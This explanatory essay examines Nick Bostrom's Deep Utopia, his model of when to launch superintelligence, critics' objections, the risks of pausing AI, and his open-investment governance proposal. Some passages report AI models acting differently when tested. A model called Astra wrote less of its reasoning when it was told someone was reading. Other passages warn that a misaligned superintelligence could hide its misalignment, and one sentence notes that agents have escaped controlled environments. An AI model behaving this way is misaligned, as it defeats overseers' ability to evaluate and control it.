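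The Bayesian Investor reviewer presumed that Bostrom had another motive for writing the book, which was to reduce the risk of a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt in the *Dune* novels after which humanity gives up thinking machines. The timing fits Bostrom's interview with Read, but his worry about a ban was recent then, and he had probably begun the book, which is more than 500 pages long, before that worry arose. The book would also be a strange way to calm people down, because it describes in great detail the fear that AI will make people useless, and Bostrom told Greenberg that he was not trying to "sell utopia".

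### Is the book optimistic?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom claims that life could be very good if AI goes well. He does not claim that AI probably will go well, and the book could not support that claim, because its premise is that AI has gone well.

Bostrom still sounded worried in interviews from the time, which fits this reading. When Cuthbertson asked whether the world was heading for utopia or dystopia, Bostrom answered, "We're moving towards both, rapidly." He also said that things could still go catastrophically wrong before anyone could choose a future.

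Bostrom has reservations even about his conditional claim. He told Greenberg that he was "ultimately optimistic about the possibility" of a wonderful life in a post-instrumental world, but that people might first have to give up or rethink some of their values. In his WIRED interview that spring, according to The Decoder, he said superintelligence would undermine much of what people now consider the whole point of human existence.

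Bostrom had also held these hopes for a long time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined the happiness of each possible future life as a single teardrop, and calculated that together they could refill the Earth's oceans every second for an immensely long time. He added, "It is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy." He was using the promise of a good future as a reason to be careful. The same reasoning applies to *Deep Utopia*. If life in a solved world would be wonderful, both a permanent ban and an AI catastrophe would be greater losses. Someone could finish the book wanting AI developers to go faster, or to take much more care.

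### Would everyone get a share?

Hanson thought it quite unlikely that people like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world with far more capable minds in it. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, also doubted the assumption of good government, complaining that Bostrom forgets that some people in utopia will be "more equal than others".

Levy put this objection to Bostrom in their 2026 interview for WIRED. The United States is already very rich, he said, but its government denies services to the poor and directs rewards to the wealthy, apparently with public support. He expected that even if AI produced enough for everyone, not everyone would get it. "You might be right," Bostrom answered. He said he had started by assuming that everything goes extremely well. He added that everybody would get a share if people did "a reasonably good job on governance".

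Levy said he was more worried about how people would support themselves than about the meaning of life. Bostrom replied that the book is about many values besides meaning, and that AI could free people from drudgery. He thought it sad that people give up perhaps half their waking hours to work they neither enjoy nor believe in, and called this "a partial form of slavery". According to Index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*, he suggested that people could enter a "great retirement" and turn to aesthetic, spiritual or creative activities.

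Bostrom's answer describes what people would gain from a fair share of the wealth, but Levy had asked whether they would get one. The answer is consistent with the book, since he never claimed that abundance would be enough without good government, but it leaves the most pressing problem for others to solve. The change that would free people from work would also take away most people's income and their power to bargain by refusing to work. They would then depend on whoever controlled the AI systems, or on a government willing to tax them.

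Great abundance would at least make generosity cheap. If the economy became a thousand times larger, 1% of its output could give everyone ten times today's average income. But someone would still have to decide to give that share away, and Levy argued that rich societies already fail to do this when they could easily afford it.

The quality of life after superintelligence also affects how much danger is worth accepting to reach it. In one of the book's thought experiments, which Davis describes, a coin toss gives a person either a perfect life or death, and Bostrom asks at what odds she should accept. If she goes by expected value, counts death as zero, and thinks the perfect life would be worth ten times the one she would otherwise have, she should accept up to a 90% chance of dying. Most people would want far better odds. But Bostrom made a similar comparison for everyone now alive in his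 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence, which included how much better their lives might become.

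## When does he think speed is worth the risk to people alive today?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when developers should launch superintelligence if only people already alive count. He leaves the impersonal view for future work, though he admitted in a note on the LessWrong version that this work "might never get done". He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status, which he thinks matter but are harder to handle. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

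He advised LessWrong readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is fair because he chose most of them for illustration and none is a forecast. But working through them shows which few assumptions his conclusions mostly depend on.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom rejects some critics' comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, while nobody alive today is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

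He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising chance of dying each day. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Waiting may be worthwhile if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, though she could die in the meantime.

The analogy fits some people much better than others. A heart patient with months to live has little to lose, but a healthy 25-year-old could lose more than half a century of life. A failed operation also kills only the patient, whereas in Bostrom's version it could kill everyone.

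### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once, and that after a successful one medicine reverses ageing, so that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

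Let x be P(doom), which in this paper means the probability that AI causes human extinction. Launching gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. So launching raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on what superintelligence does about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also considers quality of life. If life were twice as good after a successful launch, the two limits would rise to about 99% and 67%.

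On LessWrong, one commenter objected that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely people are to get life extension without superintelligence. He does examine a medical breakthrough as a variation on his main models, but he gives it no probability. Even a 20% chance of reaching 1,400 years through ordinary medical research would raise life expectancy without superintelligence to 312 years (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400) and lower the limit from 97% to about 78%.

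Another commenter pointed out that death is not the worst possible outcome. People who controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else forever. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would be about 49%. Bostrom's figures leave out this kind of failure, even though he warned Read in 2023 about AI making tyranny permanent.

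### How long is it worth waiting?

Developers can also launch later, after researchers have made AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best number of years to wait, t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- p₀ is P(doom) if developers launched today;
- m₀ is the yearly rate at which people die before the launch, which is 1/40 or 0.025;
- m₁ is the yearly rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400 or about 0.0007;
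- r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so progress of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

To see where this comes from, let p be the risk at a given moment and consider waiting slightly longer. The cost is that some people die who would have lived through a successful launch, at a yearly rate of m₀(1 − p). The benefit is that research makes the launch safer, at a yearly rate of rp. There is also a small term, m₁, for the life people enjoy in the meantime. They should launch when the cost and benefit are equal, which happens when

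p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

So there is a fixed level of risk at which to launch, and t* is the time research takes to reach it. With progress of 10% a year, this level is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%.

The best choice is to launch once the chance that everyone dies is 19% or lower. A starting risk of 5% is already below that level, so people would launch at once. Research takes about eight months to lower the risk to 19% from 20%, and about 9.4 years from 50%. These results match Bostrom's table of optimal delays, which gives 8.1 months and 9.4 years. People who start at 50% therefore wait much longer than those who start at 20%, but launch at the same risk.

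One entry in the table looks like a mistake. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but his formula gives about 31 years.

The level of risk at which to launch depends mainly on how fast research is going:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch once P(doom) is below |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
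| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

In Bostrom's analysis, the best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses fairly slowly. He favours an early launch if that research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or if it is very slow, because people would die while waiting and get little safety in return.

Bostrom's calculation favours launching superintelligence immediately even if it had a 95% chance of killing everyone and researchers had no idea how to make it safer. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years, while not building it is worth 40. This result is hard to accept, because most people would say not to build superintelligence in that case.

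The loss from waiting longer than the model's optimal delay can also be very small. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, launching at once gives people an expected 1,120 years. Waiting the optimal eight months adds less than one year to that. Waiting five years would leave them with about 1,094 years, a loss of just over 2%, and P(doom) would fall to about 12%. Someone with almost any additional reason to avoid extinction would prefer the longer wait.

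If the best wait in the model is three years today, it will be two years next year, because a year of research will have lowered the risk and brought it closer to the level at which people should launch. One LessWrong commenter had worried that people would put off launching forever, because they could run the model again next year, with 40 years still left to live on average, and get three years again.

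### Impatience, a better life and caution

Bostrom then adds assumptions about what people want, starting with a constant discount rate. At an annual rate of 3%, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today.

In the launch-now-or-never choice, this shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

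A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life would be twice as good, the 44% rises to about 72%. Impatience can then be a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But the effect of quality levels off, because a better future is also a stronger reason to make sure of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and progress of 10% a year, it is worth waiting whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life might become.

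Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He uses a standard economic formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, with the rate of decline based on studies of how people value length of life. Under this formula, someone would need about a 60% chance of success before risking death to double their remaining years. This caution matters much less when the possible gain is from 40 years to 1,400, which is 35 times as long. In the simplest choice, it lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to about 93%.

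The table shows how these assumptions change the best waiting time when research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
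| Life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Caution about gambles | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the answer without overturning the basic result. That is true when progress is 10% a year or faster, but much less true when research is slow. With progress of 1% a year and a starting risk of 50%, launching at once is best under the simplest timing model, but with the 3% discount rate it is best to wait 29 years. With progress of 0.1% a year and a starting risk of 95%, the discount rate lengthens the wait from 17 years to 784, which is practically the same as never for people alive today.

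### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Research has made steady progress so far. Bostrom thinks its pace would change over time, and that the best moment to pause is just after AGI becomes possible.

Until they have the real system, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which of their methods will still work later. Once they have it, they can study it directly, run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use its abilities to help with their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point. But researchers would solve the easiest problems first, so the gains would shrink.

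In his scenarios, research removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year before AGI. Once AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for a few weeks or months, then falls to 25% for about a year, 5% or 10% for several more years, and only 2% after that.

Suppose the fastest period lasts four months and the next one lasts a year. Together they cut the risk in half in 16 months, which would take more than six years if the risk fell by 10% a year. If AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone when it first became possible, the risk after those 16 months would be 25%. If research then slowed so that the risk fell by only 5% a year, the simplest timing model would favour launching at that point, because it favours a launch at any risk below about 32%.

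Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means moving quickly toward AGI and then slowing down at the end, as a ship does near the dock. When he lets the decision-maker choose both the speed of development and the length of the final pause, it is often best to reach AGI sooner than would happen anyway. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He doubts that anyone can change the speed of development very much, though, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition. Company leaders or governments may have more control over the final pause.

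Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on the windfall, which he supports with reasons but no measurements. It also assumes that a system is harmless until somebody deploys it. He acknowledges that there may be a series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but says his reasoning should still apply. That is doubtful if a system can do serious damage while researchers are still studying it, and AI agents have already escaped from controlled environments. One LessWrong commenter compared the strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

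Bostrom sees danger in this period but mostly treats it as a reason to keep the pause short. If death rates doubled, the best pause would be somewhat shorter. If a treatment for ageing were coming, the best pause would be longer. With a treatment that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, people would lose about as much by waiting 50 years to launch as they now lose by waiting less than ten.

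### What safety tests add

Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. In his model, the risk of extinction when AGI becomes possible is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing extinction fails a test 30% of the time, so a single result does little to distinguish between similar levels of risk but can reveal a very dangerous system.

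The first test result can change the decision. The seven risks average 50%, or 40% after the first reduction. If the system passes, a developer who updates by the rules of probability should lower that 40% to about 24%, and if it fails she should raise it to about 64%. She should therefore launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom finds that in most cases she should expect a short delay, and that she will typically launch within a year or two if the risk turns out not to be high.

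He notes that tests are useful only if people are willing to act on the results. The tests also have to measure the danger accurately. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or how intelligent it is. Such a system would pass the tests more easily than Bostrom assumes, and each pass would make developers more confident without good reason.

### Who gains most from an early launch?

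The best launch date depends on the person. Someone with ten years left loses far more by waiting than someone with sixty. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, then under the simplest timing model it is best for the first person to launch when the risk is about 48%, and for the second when it is about 13%. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable also have less to lose, so an earlier date is better for them.

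Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, should want superintelligence sooner than his other calculations suggest. The sick and the old have little time to wait for it to become safer, and poor people can generally expect to die earlier than rich people.

Bostrom considers an objection he calls the "full cup" view, which holds that it is bad to die before about 70 but that living far beyond that adds little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date would be significantly later. He rejects this view because old age now usually comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who found that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at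 most one month of a remaining year to have excellent health for the rest of it.

That is good evidence that old people value their next year, but we can infer very little from it about how much anyone would value a thousandth year, and most of Bostrom's 1,400 come from such distant years. Bostrom also assumes in his argument about the poor that they would share in the benefits, which Levy doubted.

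### Häggström's objections

Häggström accepts that building an aligned superintelligence would probably lead to radical life extension. He also doesn't think Bostrom has abandoned his earlier view that AI could well cause extinction. He objects mainly to what Bostrom left out.

Häggström's first objection is that the analysis leaves out future people, which he finds very unlike Bostrom. He calls the passage where Bostrom sets them aside "a kind of deniability clause", because he thinks it lets Bostrom promote a reckless policy and, if anyone complains, reply that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first, since the other half may come too late.

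Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction in the LessWrong comments. He expected people to use the paper to support a vague feeling that faster is better, then retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom replied that this was plausible and that the same happens with much of his other writing. He said he had "no comparative advantage" in staying on message.

In the same reply, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics gives each theory some votes. He wanted to find out what this caucus would vote for.

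This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle, abstract and introduction. But he sometimes writes as though it didn't apply. Another LessWrong critic complained that Bostrom calls surgery the right analogy for superintelligence without adding that this holds only on one moral view. The two copies of the paper also differ at an important point. In the copy on his own website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong copy he writes only that this becomes "plausible", which fits his argument much better.

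Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts only how long and how well people live, and ignores most of what they want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

If he is right, people either don't value very long lives much or also care about something else. Someone who cares only about the length of her own life and refuses a 10% risk must think that 1,400 years is at most about 11% better than 40. Some people may think that. Others probably refuse because they want their children to outlive them or humanity to continue.

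Bostrom agreed with Kulveit that people have such preferences. In the paper, he argues that family ties may roughly cancel out, since grandparents want more time for their grandchildren but young people want their grandparents saved quickly. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he had "(lamely) set aside". Leaving it out is a gap even in an analysis of people alive today, because many of them have that wish.

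### Does anyone have to agree?

Häggström complains most angrily that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, because one refusal would then be enough to prohibit superintelligence.

Bostrom's own surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds are. Kulveit objected on LessWrong that in Bostrom's version a social planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but somebody can still analyse the options to help her choose. In the same way, one can study the consequences of launching superintelligence without deciding who should have the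 power to launch it. He added that the outcome will probably depend on processes that are not morally ideal or fully legitimate.

This answers the charge that his calculation takes the decision away from people, but not Häggström's argument for a vote, which is that the people taking the risk won't ask for one. A vote would still leave a problem of consent, because if a majority chose to wait 40 years, many old and sick people who wanted to take the risk would die without having agreed to the delay.

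### Is it like killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that P(doom) could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A LessWrong commenter objected that the simplest model therefore treats two very different choices as equally good. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years.

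Almost everyone would find the second choice horrifying. But the commenter argued that the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the second leaves survivors who can have children and rebuild. If the second is unacceptable, it's hard to see how the first could be acceptable.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simplest model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and he built the later models to include some of what it ignores. He also offered two reasons to treat the choices differently. Killing people in a lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. And a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance still produces very unequal results, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

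The first reason may help defend a government that fails to stop a launch, but it is a much weaker defence of the developers who carry one out. The second is consistent, but accepting it means counting the absence of survivors if things go wrong as a point in favour of the first choice, because nobody would be left better off than the dead.

The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem, since the best time to launch can come while the risk is still high. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in the simplest timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. Bostrom's reply refutes the claim that he endorsed a 97% risk, but the objection still shows how much he left out when he stopped counting the survivors' descendants.

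Applying his rule to the past shows this too. If a king in 1500 could have given everyone an elixir with a 90% chance of killing them all and a 10% chance of letting them live for 1,400 years, they would have gained about 100 years of life on average, so under his rule they should have drunk it. But they would very probably have died out, and then nobody alive today would have been born.

Bostrom argued on LessWrong that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. For example, they spend far more on services for people today than on storing nuclear waste safely. His critic agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic's argument is more convincing, because even a little concern for the future is enough to change the result.

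### If future generations count

Another commenter suggested testing this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They would then wait past the date that is best for themselves until they had lost that much.

Someone with the full impersonal view would care about the probability that humanity survives and flourishes, so individual deaths during the wait would matter very little by comparison. She would still have a reason not to wait forever, because each year brings some chance, b, that another disaster ends humanity's prospects. To maximise the chance of a good future, she should launch when P(doom) has fallen to b/(b + r). Bostrom cites an earlier model that weighs the same two risks.

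If b is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the risk from AI each year, that level is about 0.9%. The best waiting times are then very different from his:

| Starting P(doom) | Only people alive today count | They give up 10% of their life expectancy | Only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | 5 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |

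In the middle column, people who start at 20% or 50% launch with a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. In the last column, the risk is below 1% in every case.

The gap between the two views can widen after the windfall. In the earlier example, the risk had fallen to 25% after 16 months of fast research, and launching then was best for people now alive. If research after that removed only 2% of the risk each year, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait another 83 years. Bostrom had defended the same preference for safety over speed in *Astronomical Waste*.

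But b should include every way that waiting could ruin the future, including, on Bostrom's view, a pause that turns into a permanent ban. If that possibility raised b to 1% a year, and research again removed 10% of the risk each year, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would fall from 38 years to 17. From a starting risk of 5%, launching at once would be best.

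## Which pauses and rules does he accept, and which does he fear?

Bostrom's calculations treat the launch date as something one person could choose, but he drops that assumption towards the end of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says his results don't support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the date, people disagree about what it should be, and someone who pushes for a good pause may get a bad one. But he still compares three kinds of pause and clearly prefers some to others.

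### Who pauses, and for how long?

Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading company "relatively attractive". A company that reached AGI a few months before anyone else could use some or all of that lead for extra precautions and still launch first. Nobody would need to create a regulator, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. If the case for caution was very strong by then, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps with some encouragement from the government. But every other company that caught up would also have to agree, so the pause would end sooner or later.

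A government moratorium can last longer than the leading company's own pause because it also binds that company's domestic rivals. Bostrom thinks this makes it more likely to outlast its usefulness. A moratorium also brings dangers that a company's own pause mostly avoids. Officials might slow safety work with paperwork, move AI development into the military, or use AI to take more power than the law gives them.

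An international prohibition could prevent some of this if it covered all new frontier systems and inspectors could check compliance, because no signatory could then exempt its own army. But a prohibition that worked would stop development everywhere, and Bostrom thinks it could become permanent. The body enforcing it might also grow into a global totalitarian system. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in the states least willing to cooperate and in the secret programmes of states that had signed.

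| | Leading company spends its lead | Government moratorium | International prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | One government | The states that sign |
| What ends it | A rival catches up | The government lifts it | The states agree to end it, or it expires |
| Safety it buys | A few months of work at present | Possibly years, unless work moves abroad or to the military | Possibly the most, if inspectors can verify it |
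| How it could become permanent | Hardly at all | Stigma makes it too unpopular to lift | Strict enforcement leaves nowhere to resume |

Under Bostrom's illustrative numbers, a company with a three-month lead could cut the risk by only about a quarter, for example from 50% to 37%, even at the 70% yearly rate of safety progress he assumes just after AGI becomes possible. Halving the risk would take the 16 months described earlier. No company has a lead that long. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to "a small number of months".

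### Fourteen ways to do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. One is that legislators might respond to calls for a pause with bad regulation that slows down useful products and does nothing about the real dangers. People who could be making AI safer might then spend their time on compliance instead.

Bostrom also worries that during a pause, work might continue underground or move to less scrupulous developers. States might agree to pause and then cheat, or accuse each other of cheating until the dispute turns into a conflict.

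A pause could also militarise AI. If it exempted national security, the most advanced work would move to people who are more interested in destructive uses and answer less to the public. Bostrom suspects they might also be less competent at alignment. Even a failed campaign for a pause could have a similar effect by convincing governments that AI is a strategic prize worth racing for.

Four of the fourteen are kinds of backlash. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If nobody listened to the campaigners and no catastrophe followed, people would take later warnings less seriously. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and attitudes could become too polarised for careful policy. AI companies might unite defensively, play down the risk and push safety researchers aside.

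Bostrom also worries that a pause could lead to sudden catch-up, which researchers call an overhang. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models, but better chips and algorithms together keep making training four times as effective each year. After three years, developers could make a 64-fold jump at once. Without the pause, they would have taken three smaller steps and had a year to learn from each. If the pause lasted long enough, people might run dangerous systems on ordinary home computers, where nobody could regulate them.

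Waiting has other risks. A pause could cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is. The world would also remain exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced. Some effects could be permanent, since the apparatus that enforces a pause could make society more totalitarian, or a short moratorium could turn into the "permaban" discussed earlier.

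Bostrom calls these dangers "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell much from the length of the list about whether a pause is a good idea. At least four of the dangers come from campaigning and could happen without a pause. He also mentions that campaigns might do good even if they fail, by increasing funding for safety research or making the world prepare more seriously for AGI, but he doesn't compare these benefits with the harms.

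Some of the dangers are also unlikely to occur together. A pause that fails to stop secret programmes, for example, is unlikely to keep superintelligence from ever being built. Other dangers depend on how the pause is designed. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want covers computing infrastructure and research into algorithms, so developers would have much less to catch up on when it ended. But it would need far more enforcement, which makes Bostrom's worry about totalitarianism more serious. His list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a specific proposal.

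He thinks the same questions about timing matter for policies with other aims. Chip export controls, taxes on data centres and laws against laying off workers would all probably slow AI somewhat. Someone deciding whether to support them would want to know if slower progress is good or bad.

### Rules that don't stop development

A government could let companies develop and deploy AGI only once they had met safety standards. Companies would then know what they had to do to proceed, and the restriction would end for any that did it. Bostrom thinks this might be better than an outright moratorium in theory, but that in practice it could be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

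OpenAI's release of its model Astra shows why the criteria are hard to write. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra recognised around half the time that researchers were testing it. Astra also wrote much less of its reasoning when they told it somebody was reading. Good behaviour in such tests may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

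A licensing law would have to settle who must prove what in a case like this, because two laws with the same tests could have opposite effects. If companies had to show that a model was safe, the regulator should have refused permission, but if the regulator had to show that it was dangerous, OpenAI could have gone ahead. The first kind of law could also become the permanent ban that Bostrom fears if nobody found a reliable way to prove safety.

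He has fewer reservations about safety testing and alignment research, which he had already told Read and Greenberg he supported. In his 2026 interview with Watson, he said that superintelligence would need a regulatory framework that changes with the technology. He also wanted to stop people from using AI for autonomous weapons, cyberweapons, totalitarian surveillance and propaganda. Alignment research alone would not prevent these uses, because a company could build a perfectly aligned system and still sell it for any of them.

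Bostrom also wants developers to be able to pause at the most important stages. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his July 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, reports that he thought a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make the outcome vastly safer. But he doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible, given commercial competition and the race between the United States and China.

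Bostrom suggests a limited agreement for a situation in which American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced as dangerous systems come within reach, and neither has enough of a lead to pause alone. Both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and use the time to work on critical safety problems, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. This international pause would have an end date and wouldn't require a world authority with broad powers. Bostrom says only that it "might be possible", so it is an option he would welcome more than a plan he has worked out.

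### Leaving AGI to companies that anyone can invest in

Bostrom had set out a more detailed proposal the year before in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He argues that companies should develop AGI under government rules while people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The proposal relies on existing property law, which he expects to hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for the purpose. It also gives powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the project instead of seizing or sabotaging it.

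In one version, a single American company, AGI Corp, leads the field. Foreign governments may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The United States promises not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it, and may help it by restricting its competitors or letting it buy them. In another version, several companies compete, much as they do now. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom described the model as "basically the status quo". He said he was not proposing it with great conviction, but wanted people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

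Bostrom compares it with three alternatives. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be a programme run by the American government. A "CERN for AGI" would be a joint international laboratory, like the one near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider. An "Intelsat for AGI" would copy the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network. That consortium's member states held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

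Bostrom thinks a national project would concentrate power and leave out the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States. An international laboratory would be fairer, but it would be slow to set up and need huge public funding, and staff from all over the world would make it hard to prevent espionage. A consortium like Intelsat comes closer to his model, but private investors could not join, so the business and political elites of member countries would have less reason to defend it.

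None of these models would stop anyone else from building AGI. Intelsat, for example, did not stop the Soviet Union from setting up its own satellite system, Intersputnik. Bostrom points out that a single worldwide project would need a separate agreement to close down its rivals.

His case for fairness is weaker than it looks. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and nobody else owns at all, so both are extremely unequal. Control of AGI Corp could be much more concentrated than ownership, because in his example some shares carry ten or a thousand times as many votes as others, and founders might get the shares with the most votes. He does suggest that charities and governments could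 buy shares for people too poor to invest.

Bostrom acknowledges several other weaknesses:

- a government may be tempted to seize a company that makes enormous profits and that people blame for taking their jobs;
- China and other rivals may build their own AGI even if they own shares in an American company, though perhaps with less urgency;
- other countries may see a foreign company as a less legitimate project than one their governments run together;
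- most of the tax would go to the host country.

One unusual way Bostrom suggests to protect foreign investors from expropriation is to give each of a group of countries a cryptographic key. The countries would use their keys to send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. No country could shut the data centres down alone, but two-thirds of the group could. The same mechanism could enforce an international pause, but it has the familiar problem that the countries might never agree to switch the data centres back on.

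### How the company could stop

The 2025 proposal leaves room for a government to halt AI. In Bostrom's American example, the government could stop AGI Corp from developing more advanced models until the company met certain safety and security standards. In the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he called this a "dual veto". A dangerous step would need approval from both the company and the government, whereas in a national project the government alone would decide. But two vetoes are safer only if at least one side is willing to use its veto, and both may want to stay ahead of China.

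Bostrom doubts that written rules could keep up if AI advanced very quickly. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgement because no set of regulations can cover everything that might happen. The government might therefore place its own representatives inside the AI company or meet regularly with its leaders. This avoids the difficulty of writing precise safety criteria, but he admits that it makes the result depend on a few people's competence and values.

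The number of companies may matter more for safety than who owns them. In an appendix, Bostrom says the leading developer may need to slow down at some critical level, and has less room to do so if others are close behind. A single company with a large lead could take its time, but this again raises the risk that a dominant developer never launches, and it gives one company a great deal of power. Bostrom does not choose between one company and many, so he leaves open whether any developer would have the lead that his preferred kind of pause requires.

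According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, critics noticed that the model does little to bring about a pause. Bostrom replied that he could extend it to cover most of what they found missing, but that pausing AI would fit better in a different proposal. The same overview rates the model's ability to enforce safety standards as medium, better than the present arrangement but slightly worse than the three government-run alternatives. These ratings, which are partly the overview's own judgement, suggest that Bostrom gives up some control over safety for a plan that companies might accept and that governments could set up in months instead of years.

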